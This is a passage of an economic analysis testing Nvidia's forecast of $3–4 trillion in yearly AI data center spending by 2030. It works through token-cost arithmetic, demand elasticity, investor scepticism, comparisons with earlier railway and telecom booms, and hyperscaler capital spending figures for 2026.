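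Meta had roughly $200 billion in advertising sales in 2025, so a 3% gain in revenue would be worth about $6 billion a year. Clicks and conversions do not translate exactly into revenue, and the figures are Meta's own, repeated by a supplier. They are still useful evidence, because Meta can compare users who see the new system's choices with users who do not. They suggest that the first large models paid off in advertising, but they do not show how much the next ones will add. The gain on Instagram was smaller in the second report, which could be an early sign of diminishing returns or the result of a smaller upgrade. The two Facebook figures are not comparable, because one counts conversions and the other counts clicks.

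Kress also cited ordinary businesses in November 2025. She said that Salesforce's engineers became at least 30% more productive at writing code after adopting an AI tool, and that Unilever halved some of its content costs. Savings like these explain why a company would pay for AI but not how much, and the amount a company saves limits what the tool is worth to it.

### A thousand times the computation at what price?

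Nvidia's argument is weakest where it infers spending from the amount of computation. If the cost per unit of computation stayed the same, a thousandfold increase would raise the old budget of $300–400 billion a year to $300–400 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Nobody expects spending to rise that much, because computation keeps getting cheaper, and Nvidia itself advertises how quickly the cost is falling.

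In February Kress said that the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, produced tokens at up to 35 times lower cost than Hopper. If computation rose a thousandfold and its cost fell 35-fold, spending would multiply by about 29 (1,000 ÷ 35), to $9–11 trillion a year, far above the forecast. A second 35-fold fall in cost would reduce the factor to about 0.8 (1,000 ÷ 1,225), and the world would be spending less than it did before AI.

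The second fall is no longer hypothetical. In February, Nvidia promised that its Rubin chips would cut the cost per token by up to ten times compared with Blackwell. By August, Kress was claiming a 35-fold reduction for Vera Rubin compared with Blackwell Ultra, the generation the February comparison ended with.

Based on Nvidia's other figures, the second reduction may be smaller. In February it also said that the GB300 had up to 50 times Hopper's performance per watt. Nvidia's equipment for each gigawatt cost about 1.4 times as much, so equipment cost per token should have fallen about 36-fold, which matches the claim. For Vera Rubin, Kress gave 30 times the output per megawatt at 1.6 times the equipment price, which works out to a 19-fold reduction. Nvidia may have used different models or response speeds for the two August figures, and including buildings and power could make the reduction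 somewhat larger. The table gives all three possibilities.

| Assumed fall in the cost of computation | Total fall | Spending compared with the old budget | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 times | $300–400 trillion |
| Hopper to GB300, 35-fold | 35-fold | 29 times | $9–11 trillion |
| The same, then 10-fold (February claim for Rubin) | 350-fold | 2.9 times | $0.9–1.1 trillion |
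| The same, then 19-fold (from August output and prices) | About 660-fold | 1.5 times | $450–600 billion |
| The same, then 35-fold (August claim) | 1,225-fold | 0.8 times | $245–325 billion |

Spending of $3–4 trillion a year is ten times the old budget. If the world used a thousand times as much computation as before, spending would reach that level only if the cost per unit of computation fell a hundredfold and no further. If that cost fell 1,225-fold, the world would have to use about 12,000 times as much computation as before.

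The illustration is crude. Huang's thousandfold figure compares AI with classical computing, while the 35-fold figures compare the cost of tokens on different AI machines. The 35-fold figures are also best cases. In November 2025 Nvidia claimed only a tenfold reduction from the H200, a late Hopper chip, to Blackwell when running one popular model. Companies also keep old machines for years, so the average cost of a token falls more slowly than the cost on the newest rack. On the other hand, the table leaves out savings from moving work from CPUs to Hopper, and it stops at Vera Rubin. According to Kerravala, Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028.

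So the thousandfold claim supports the forecast only if use grows considerably faster than cost falls. Nvidia's executives clearly believe it will. In his February answer, Huang gave reasons to expect much greater use, but he did not compare that growth with the fall in cost.

### When cheaper tokens mean more spending

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. When the elasticity is exactly one, greater use cancels out the lower price and total spending stays the same. A price cut increases spending when the elasticity is above one and reduces it when the elasticity is below one.

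For large price changes, if the price falls by a factor of *k* and the elasticity is *e*, use rises by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, and spending by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1). In August, Kress said the top five hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026. The next table starts from that figure and applies the formula to a 35-fold fall in price. It makes the simplifying assumption that capex rises in line with what customers spend on tokens.

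| Elasticity | Growth in use | Change in spending | From $800 billion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17 times | Halves | $0.4 trillion |
| 1.0 | 35 times | None | $0.8 trillion |
| 1.1 | 50 times | 1.4 times | $1.1 trillion |
| 1.4 | 145 times | 4.1 times | $3.3 trillion |

Small differences in the elasticity of demand greatly change how much spending grows. A single 35-fold price cut would raise spending enough to reach the forecast if elasticity were 1.4, but would leave it far short if elasticity were 1.1.

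An elasticity above one is unusual for necessities. People do not eat four times as much salt when its price halves. Elasticities this high are more common when a lower price makes new uses possible. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because factories and railways could afford steam power for many more purposes. AI executives often refer to this effect, known as the Jevons paradox.

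Spending can also rise without any fall in price. If an AI agent becomes good enough to do an accountant's work, companies will want more tokens at every price. Economists call this a shift in demand, and elasticity does not measure it. Much of what Nvidia says about agents concerns this kind of change, so a low elasticity would weaken the forecast but not refute it.

### The DeepSeek scare

Investors had already panicked once over cheaper AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models on many tests and cost far less to use. DeepSeek had said the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was still far below what investors thought such a model required.

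On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Investors feared that if developers could make good models with so few chips, they would buy fewer of them. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox and predicting that cheaper AI would lead to much greater use.

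January 27 was the first day of Nvidia's fiscal 2026, a year in which its data center revenue rose 68%. R1 was partly a reason for greater use, since a reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each step uses tokens. By November 2025 Nvidia was using R1 to demonstrate how cheaply Blackwell could produce tokens.

Those who sold in January were wrong about the following year, and Nadella's prediction looks good. But the episode is weak evidence about elasticity. Models also became more capable in 2025, agents began to spread, and cloud companies were competing to build data centers. Sales could have risen for those reasons even if customers had hardly responded to lower prices.

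### What customers have done as prices changed

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct estimate, based on records of what customers bought. It studied use of AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It estimated short-run price elasticities "just above one" and concluded that the Jevons paradox had limited scope.

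At an elasticity of, say, 1.1, lower prices alone would leave spending in 2030 well short of $3 trillion. Nvidia could fairly object that the estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run. A developer can send a few more requests the day after a price cut, but needs months to design a product that was previously too expensive to offer. Long-run elasticities are often higher for this reason. The estimate could also be too high, because when one model becomes cheaper, some of its new customers switch from other models, which does not increase total use.

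Over a longer period, the price of a given level of intelligence has dropped roughly a thousandfold, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version of this research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of comparable ability.

Yet the average price customers paid per token, weighted by use, had stayed relatively flat, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk Fradkin gave that November. Customers evidently kept moving to better and more expensive models as the older ones became cheap. This is some of the best outside evidence for Nvidia's position. If the average price stays flat, spending grows about as fast as the number of tokens, and the arithmetic that reduces a thousandfold rise in computation to almost no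 rise in spending no longer applies to what customers pay. The flat average also suggests that Nvidia depends on developers continuing to release models good enough to be worth the higher price.

In 2026 the list prices of some leading models rose. The investor Tunguz noted in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12. He also quoted the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying they could not meet demand. Amazon's Andy Jassy expected the shortage to last through 2027.

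Prices have risen and capacity is sold out, so demand has been growing faster than supply. Lower prices cannot explain that growth, so the likelier explanation is that AI has become more useful, which favors Nvidia's account of agents. The shortage also means that no one has yet seen what happens when tokens are both plentiful and cheap. During a shortage, a cloud company with more efficient machines can keep most of the savings as profit, and its customers see little of the 35-fold reduction that Nvidia advertises.

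Token counts are harder to find. On its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025, Nvidia said that Microsoft had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. Despite this growth, spending would halve if the price of a token fell tenfold over the same period. In February 2026 Huang said that token production was growing exponentially, but he gave no number. Neither he nor Kress gave a total in August.

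Nvidia's sales are a rough guide to how many tokens its customers expect to sell. Its data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 2.1 times its level a year earlier, and Kress had expected Vera Rubin to provide about a fifth of it. If Vera Rubin produces tokens at one thirty-fifth of the old cost, and everything else Nvidia sold was as productive per dollar as its equipment the year before, then each dollar bought nearly eight times as much token capacity on average. The quarter's machines could therefore produce about 16 times as many tokens as those sold a year earlier. If the cost per token fell 19-fold instead, as Nvidia's own output and price figures imply, they could produce nearly ten times as many.

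In November, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%. Customers would not buy so much capacity unless they expected to use it, although buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Grace Blackwell systems took. The cloud companies will therefore soon have better information about demand than their order books provide.

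## Why investors and critics doubted it

When Huang defended the forecast on an earnings call in February 2026, Nvidia's share price was slightly lower than it had been in October 2025, although quarterly revenue had grown by about a fifth in between. The company's market value had reached $5 trillion that October, according to MarketMinute (2026), a market commentary service. Just before Schneider asked about the $3–4 trillion, Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, said that however good the results were, "the stock hasn't really gone up much" (AllMind's *Q4 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*).

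Arcuri thought the shares were cheap and asked why Nvidia did not spend more of the roughly $100 billion in cash he expected it to generate that year on buying them back. Kress replied that supporting suppliers and AI developers was one of the most important uses of the money, though buybacks would continue.

The first response to the results was mildly positive. Axios' *Nvidia posts earnings record* reported a rise of about 3% in after-hours trading, while Oreskovic put it at less than 1%. Both could be right, because few shares trade in the evening and prices move quickly. But on February 26 the shares fell by as much as 5.6% in the morning, according to AP's *Nvidia's drop drags the US market down even as most stocks rise* (2026), and closed about 5.5% lower, cutting Nvidia's market value by roughly $260 billion.

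### What the February fall measured

Some of the reasons analysts gave had nothing to do with 2030. Nguyen pointed out in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* that investors already expected Nvidia to have a very good quarter because the hyperscalers had announced higher budgets. AP wrote that such results had become so typical of Nvidia that they were "losing their oomph". Memory chips were also getting more expensive. Along with investors' doubts about AI spending, Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) mentioned that it was unclear whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200 chips that Washington had just cleared for sale.

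Other reasons bear directly on the forecast. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley said the debates about Nvidia's shares were "longer term in nature", and that the hyperscalers' free cash flow looked to be under significant pressure. *Why Nvidia stock is tanking 5% despite stellar earnings* (Gaur, 2026) reported that investors now wanted tangible evidence that AI makes money. Moore was not very worried, because he expected the growing use of inference to turn into revenue. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein saw "zero signs of slowing" in demand and was not sure what else investors wanted to hear.

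Nvidia's share price suggests that investors expected its growth to slow sharply not long after 2027. According to Rasgon, some fund managers thought the company could earn $12 or more per share in 2027, while the average analyst expected about $10. At about $185 a share, buyers were paying 15 to 19 times the next year's earnings, which is cheap for a company whose profit had nearly doubled in a year. If investors had widely believed in $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, the shares should have cost more. This evidence is imperfect, since an investor could accept the total and still expect rivals to take Nvidia's customers or force down its prices.

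Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen noticed that software shares had fallen as if AI were about to destroy the industry, while shares of AI hardware suppliers were priced for a rapid fall in demand. These views seemed to conflict, because if AI replaces that much software, somebody has to buy the hardware to run it. Both groups of investors could be right only if AI became so cheap that it ruined software companies without earning much for data center owners.

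### Extrapolating from a few good years

On the night of the call, Oreskovic, Fortune's technology editor, wrote that Huang's comments might one day be remembered as "the peak of the AI bubble". For that not to happen, he argued, the United States would have to be starting one of the greatest economic expansions in history.

Several hyperscalers had just promised roughly to double their capex. Oreskovic calculated that if the top five kept doubling their spending each year from $700 billion, they would spend $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $5.6 trillion in 2029. Another doubling would bring the total to $11.2 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of the world's expected output. Five companies cannot plausibly spend that much, so the doubling has to stop within a few years, but past spending doesn't show when.

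This is a good argument against assuming that 2026's growth rate will continue, but Nvidia's forecast does not require growth that fast. Going from $700 billion to $3–4 trillion in four years takes between two and two and a half doublings. The four largest hyperscalers' capex grew from $31 billion a decade before 2026, according to Axios, to about $650 billion in 2026, an average of about 36% a year. At that rate, the top five would spend roughly $2.4 trillion in 2030. Extrapolation therefore gives anything from $2.4 trillion to $11.2 trillion, depending on how many years the forecaster looks back, which is a reason to distrust the method.

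Spending did not peak in February 2026. Webull reported that in August Kress still expected a large rise in the top five's capex for 2027. But Oreskovic's warning was about how people will see the call in hindsight, which two more good years would not settle.

### What the best-known doubters said

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, disclosed in November 2025 that his fund had held put options on Nvidia, which gain value when the shares fall. Later that month, in a newsletter essay titled *The Cardinal Sign of a Bubble: Supply-Side Gluttony*, he argued that large and very profitable companies had driven the market of 1999 and 2000, though people remember the dot-com bubble for start-ups with no profits. He said the damage came from building far more capacity than customers needed, and he likened Nvidia to Cisco, which sold the internet's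 networking equipment.

Cisco also could not meet demand in 2000, which weakens a common defense of Nvidia, that demand exceeds supply. Cisco ordered parts well ahead to secure supply, and when customers stopped buying, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in the spring of 2001. A shortage can turn into a glut within a year, and Nvidia's supply commitments are now far larger than Cisco's were.

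The two companies also differ in ways that favor Nvidia. Investors paid more than 100 times annual earnings for Cisco at its peak, and that high price accounted for much of their loss. Many of Cisco's customers were young telecom companies that relied on borrowed money, whereas Nvidia's largest customers have big, profitable businesses, although some are now borrowing too. On the November 2025 call, Huang acknowledged the talk of a bubble and said Nvidia saw "something very different".

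In September 2025, David Einhorn, who runs the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, said he expected AI to be transformative but found the spending plans so extreme that he saw a reasonable chance of enormous losses of capital. These views are compatible because the people who pay for the first round of equipment can lose their money even if the technology changes the world.

Some technology executives also had doubts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he said on the same occasion that he expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, estimated late in 2025 that the industry's announced plans would cost about $8 trillion and require some $800 billion a year in profit just to cover the interest. Krishna's total covers several years of construction,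 and at Huang's forecast rate of $3–4 trillion a year, the world would spend that much in two to three years.

Among economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT has given the most specific reasons for doubt. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that companies could profitably automate only about 5% of what workers do within ten years, and that this would raise GDP by around 1% in total. If the same percentage held worldwide, AI would add about $1.5 trillion a year to a $150 trillion economy, half or less of what Nvidia expects the world to spend on infrastructure in a year. But Acemoglu took his figures for cost savings from experiments with early chatbots. The 5% is probably too low now that agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, and his GDP estimate depends on it.

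Jim Covello, then head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, had a similar objection in June 2024. He said that the roughly $1 trillion companies planned to spend over several years could pay off only if AI solved complex problems, which he thought it was not designed to do. He still seems right about that condition, but his view of what AI could do has held up less well. The five biggest spenders are now expected to spend more in 2027 alone than the trillion dollars he thought excessive.

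Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, has changed his mind more about the technology than about the investment. His wary December 2025 memo, *Is It a Bubble?*, warned particularly about borrowing to build when nobody knows what the returns will be. By February 2026, in *AI Hurtles Ahead*, he was much more impressed by what the technology could do, but he did not conclude that AI shares were cheap. Einhorn's position also shows how little an opinion of the technology has to affect an opinion of the investment.

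### Spending from fear

Buyers may also be building because they are afraid to stop. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought spending too little was the greater risk.

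Each executive may well be right about his own company, but together they can build too much if they all act on the same reasoning. Suppose five companies each build enough capacity to serve 30% of the market because each expects to be among the winners. Together they have built 150% of what the market needs, so a third of the capacity has no customers even if the forecast of total demand was exactly right. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when several telecom companies laid fiber along the same routes.

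The hyperscalers would answer that customers are already waiting for the capacity, citing the cloud companies' $2.5 trillion backlog. That is better evidence of demand than the telecom companies had, but much of the demand comes from a few AI developers that are competing in the same buildout.

A spending race driven by fear of falling behind makes $3 trillion a year easier to reach than a calm assessment of returns would, but it also makes the spending more fragile. If one large buyer cuts its budget without losing customers, the others will have much less reason to keep spending, and Nvidia needs the race to continue for another four years.

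### The forecaster's interest

Critics also object that Nvidia profits when people believe its forecast. The telecom boom shows how much harm such a forecast can do. In the late 1990s executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran a large part of the internet's backbone, repeatedly claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce included the claim in a 1998 report, and companies used the claim to raise money.

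In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that in 1995 and 1996 traffic had grown about as fast as WorldCom claimed, but that growth had since slowed to roughly one doubling a year. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year, so a company that believed WorldCom would have prepared for almost 2,000 times the original traffic after three years. Traffic actually grew about eightfold in that time, which was fast but far too little to fill the cables.

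WorldCom's claim about internet traffic was hard for outsiders to check because the company held the data. Nvidia's claims are easier to check. It publishes its sales every quarter, and the hyperscalers report their own capex, so investors would soon notice if spending stalled. But outsiders have no total for how many tokens people use and what they pay for them, which would be the equivalent of the internet traffic figure. Nvidia also supports its view of the market with analysts' estimates of its customers' capex, while those analysts ask Nvidia whether the market will keep growing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

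The doubters have financial interests too. Burry owned options that would pay off if Nvidia's stock fell, and he now sells subscriptions to a newsletter. The interests on both sides are a reason to give more weight to budgets and sales than to anyone's predictions, though they don't make either side wrong.

### Railways, fiber and the size of the economy

Another way to judge the forecast is to compare the spending with earlier investment booms as a share of GDP. The International Monetary Fund projects world GDP of about $150 trillion in 2030, so $3–4 trillion would be 2.0–2.7% of it.

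However, a global total is hard to compare with a boom in one country. If the United States accounted for 60% of the spending in 2030, in line with Huang's figure for its share of computing capacity, it would spend $1.8–2.4 trillion in an economy of about $37 trillion.

| Investment | Spending in one year | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About £44 million | About £630 million | 7% |
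| US telecommunications, 2000 | About $120 billion | $10.3 trillion | 1.2% |
| Top five buyers, 2026 | About $800 billion | About $125 trillion (world) | 0.6% |
| Nvidia's forecast, 2030 | $3–4 trillion | About $150 trillion (world) | 2.0–2.7% |
| US part of the forecast, at 60% | $1.8–2.4 trillion | About $37 trillion (US) | 4.9–6.5% |

Based on the table's last row, the American build-out would be four to five times as large, relative to the economy, as the telecom boom at its peak, and nearly as large as the British railway mania. The least certain number in the table is the 60% assumed for the American share of spending. Huang expected AI spending elsewhere to catch up, and if the American share were 40%, American spending would be 3.2–4.3% of GDP. Much of the equipment also comes from Asia, so the spending would add less to American output than its share of GDP.

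The railways show that a rich country can put this much of its income into one technology, so the forecast's size alone does not make it impossible. But British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, although trains still run on many of the lines. In the United States, the network builders WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, when most of the new fiber was carrying no traffic. Other companies bought capacity cheaply and later used it for video streaming and cloud computing. Cisco survived and prospered, but its share price did not return to its March 2000 peak until December 2025.

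The eventual usefulness of a railway or fiber network is a poor guide to whether its first investors will be paid. AI data centers may also leave less that is useful in the long run. An embankment or a buried cable can be used for many decades, whereas most of the money spent on an AI data center buys machines with much shorter lives.

Both booms also ended quickly. British railway investment fell by more than half within three years of its peak, and American telecom investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Data center spending could similarly pass $3 trillion in 2028, as the enthusiasts hope, and be well below that in 2030, the forecast's target year.

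### The shares after August and November

Investors reacted quite differently to the results of August 26, 2026. According to Webull, the shares closed that day at $209.66, slipped when the results came out, then rose once Kress forecast the following year's growth. They were up 4.71% in after-hours trading when The Motley Fool published *Nvidia shares jump after earnings report. Here's what has investors excited* (2026), which credited the longer-term outlook. A rise of that size adds about $240 billion to Nvidia's market value, nearly as much as the company lost in February.

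Huang also addressed the worry that the boom depended on too few customers. In the August results release from NVIDIA (2026), he said that a single AI lab had been driving the build-out a year earlier and that several were now growing in parallel. Investors evidently found a forecast for the next year more persuasive than one for 2030, perhaps because they could soon check it.

Accounts of how the shares moved in November conflict, mostly because they describe different days. Phillips (2026) reported in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* that the shares were up 2.3% within half an hour of the results on November 17. Choe (2026) reported in *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* that they rose 2.7% at first the next day and then slid 2.9%. Summaries that give a fall of 13% or 14% "after earnings" refer to Friday, November 20, when the shares closed down 14.01% at $125.53.

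That Friday's fall had more to do with the company than with its market. On the day of the results, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was investigating Nvidia, but did not say why. On Friday Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, cited Reuters' caution that investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing and that many close without action. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported that the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. Nvidia also had no permanent chief executive that week. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, who had recommended selling the shares in 2025, thought they would stabilize but that nobody would hurry to buy until they knew who would run the company.

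Still, the scandal cannot explain the whole decline. By November 20 Nvidia had lost about $2.7 trillion in market value since its peak in early October. It lost roughly $1.16 trillion of that in the seven trading sessions from November 12, the day Huang resigned, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). It had already lost the other $1.5 trillion or so by then. Some of the earlier loss came in early November, when investors learned of the board's inquiry into Huang and of chips worth billions reaching China, just as inflation figures came in high (Ehsan, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, 2026). But MarketWatch noted that investors had been questioning whether demand for AI would last even before Huang's troubles began.

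Nvidia's shares rose 31.05% to $164.50 when it reinstated Huang on November 23, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). (Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) gave 31.5%, which does not match the closing prices.) CoreWeave and Dell each gained more than 20%, so investors seem to have seen his reinstatement as good for AI infrastructure generally. James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, cautioned that it did not resolve investors' questions about the returns on AI infrastructure spending.

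The shares soon lost part of the gain. They closed at $150.49 on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise 19.88% From Nov. 20 Close Ahead of Senate Hearing* (2026). That was almost a fifth below their price after the February results, although Nvidia's quarterly revenue had grown 70% since then. On December 4, the morning after Huang testified in the Senate, the shares dropped nearly 9%. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang's Disastrous Testimony*, blamed the hearing and a delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing with the SEC. A German market report, *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026), also cited news that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, which matters more for the forecast.

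## How fast spending must grow, and how fast it is growing

Starting from a worldwide estimate for 2026, spending would have to grow by about 26–35% a year to reach $3–4 trillion in 2030. Starting from $700 billion in 2026 gives a higher rate, 44–55% a year, but that figure was analysts' February estimate for only the top five buyers, and the forecast is for the whole world.

There are four years of growth between 2026 and 2030, so the yearly rate is the fourth root of (target ÷ starting amount), minus one. For example, $3 trillion is about 4.3 times $700 billion, and 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 is also about 4.3, so the rate is 44%. The table gives the rate for five starting amounts. The total for nine companies comes from TrendForce, a market research firm, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

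| Starting amount, 2026 | What it covers | Yearly growth to reach $3 trillion | Yearly growth to reach $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 billion | Midpoint of Huang's estimate for past classical computing, often mistaken for current spending | 71% | 84% |
| $700 billion | Top five buyers, February estimate | 44% | 55% |
| $800 billion | Top five buyers, August estimate | 39% | 50% |
| $957 billion | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | 33% | 43% |
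| $1.2 trillion | All data centers worldwide (estimated below) | 26% | 35% |

If the deadline is 2029 instead of 2030, the worldwide rate rises to 36–49%.

### From five companies to the world

A large majority of the hyperscalers' capex goes to data centers. In early 2026 the market research firm Dell'Oro Group forecast nearly $600 billion in data center capital spending by the top four that year, according to Business Journal Daily. The four companies' guidance for total capex was then a little over $640 billion.

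Leaving out other spenders matters far more. Dell'Oro Group (2025) expected the top four to account for nearly half of the world's data center capex that year. On Nvidia's August 2026 call, Huang complained that most people see only the hyperscalers and the rest of the market "is invisible to everybody." Kress said neoclouds would end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At Huang's price of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, the additional 5 gigawatts would cost $250–300 billion. Some of that money was probably spent in 2025, and hyperscalers rent part of the capacity on leases that may already count toward their capex, so we can't add the whole amount to theirs.

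Nvidia's sales to buyers other than hyperscalers rose 195% in the year to the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer, while its sales to hyperscalers rose about 70%. The hyperscalers' budgets therefore probably understate both how large worldwide spending is and how fast it is growing.

Dell'Oro put worldwide data center spending at $455 billion in 2024. *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (Dell'Oro Group, 2026), released in March, reported 57% growth for 2025, which brings that year to about $710 billion. It also forecast growth of more than 50% in 2026, to over $1 trillion. Growth of exactly 50% would give $1.07 trillion. Since March, the four largest buyers have raised their budgets by at least $50 billion, and Dell'Oro Group (2026) raised its own outlook for the year in June. About $1.2 trillion is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026,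 though it could easily be off by $100 billion either way.

Server sales offer a check on this estimate. The research firm IDC put them at $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 36% higher than in the first (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*). If sales stayed at that level for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about $620 billion. Servers make up perhaps 50–60% of data center spending, which would put worldwide data center spending at $1.0–1.2 trillion. Server sales have probably kept rising since the spring, so the upper end is more likely.

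On these estimates, spending is ahead of the pace the forecast requires. It needed to grow by 33–41% a year to rise from about $710 billion in 2025 to $3–4 trillion in 2030. It appears to have grown by almost 70% in the first of those five years, which lowers the required rate for the remaining four to 26–35% a year.

The forecast could come true even if growth slowed considerably. World spending rose by about $0.5 trillion in 2026. If it rose by the same amount in each of the next four years, it would reach $3.2 trillion in 2030, although the growth rate would fall from 42% in 2027 to 19% in 2030. Reaching $4 trillion would take average increases of $0.7 trillion a year.

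### What the four largest buyers have spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Fitzgerald notes that the quarter's total was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Microsoft's figure in the table below is the total minus the other three companies' spending.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
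|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

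Part of the rise in total guidance since January comes from Microsoft, for which Fitzgerald initially had to use his own estimate. The other three companies raised their combined guidance by 10–12%. The total fell slightly in October, but only because of the late deliveries to Microsoft, which are a sign of short supply rather than weak demand.

Spending by the four will probably keep growing in the last quarter, although the guidance seems to imply that it will level off. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third. But Alphabet's and Meta's guidance implies that those two will spend $112–132 billion in the last quarter, up from $86 billion in the third. For the total to stay flat, Amazon and Microsoft would have to cut their combined spending by about 25%, which is hard to believe when both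 are short of capacity.

More likely, the figures measure slightly different things. Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures include finance leases. If Amazon and Microsoft only matched their third-quarter spending, the four companies would finish the year at $750–770 billion by his count.

Growth has been very steady for spending of this size. Dell'Oro found that the top four companies' data center capex rose 76% in 2025, and Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reported a 78% rise in the first quarter of 2026. The 84% for the third quarter covers all capex, so it is not strictly comparable, but it shows no sign of a slowdown. Sustaining this growth has reduced the companies' free cash flow.

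Rising prices account for some of the growth. In June Baron Fung, who leads Dell'Oro's data center research, said that more expensive memory and storage had substantially increased the cost of servers and would remain a major reason for higher capex during the year. Dell'Oro did not quantify the effect.

### Plans for 2027

None of the four had given a number for 2027 by the end of October. Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Amazon also believes AWS's revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance.

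Analysts' estimates run from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, but they cover different companies. In August, Kress used a figure of $1.3 trillion for the top five hyperscalers. In the same week, S&P Global Ratings published a similar estimate for six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) covers the S&P research.

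Kress's $1.3 trillion for five companies was high for its time. Morningstar estimated in *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* that the market had been expecting $1.0 trillion, "and perhaps less". In September, Goldman Sachs strategists forecast $1.2 trillion for the five largest American hyperscalers and put the Wall Street consensus at $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's Arabic newspaper report *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). That consensus is consistent with Fitzgerald's $1 trillion because it includes one more company. Kress's figure also covers five companies, so the number of companies doesn't explain why it is about $200 billion above the consensus.

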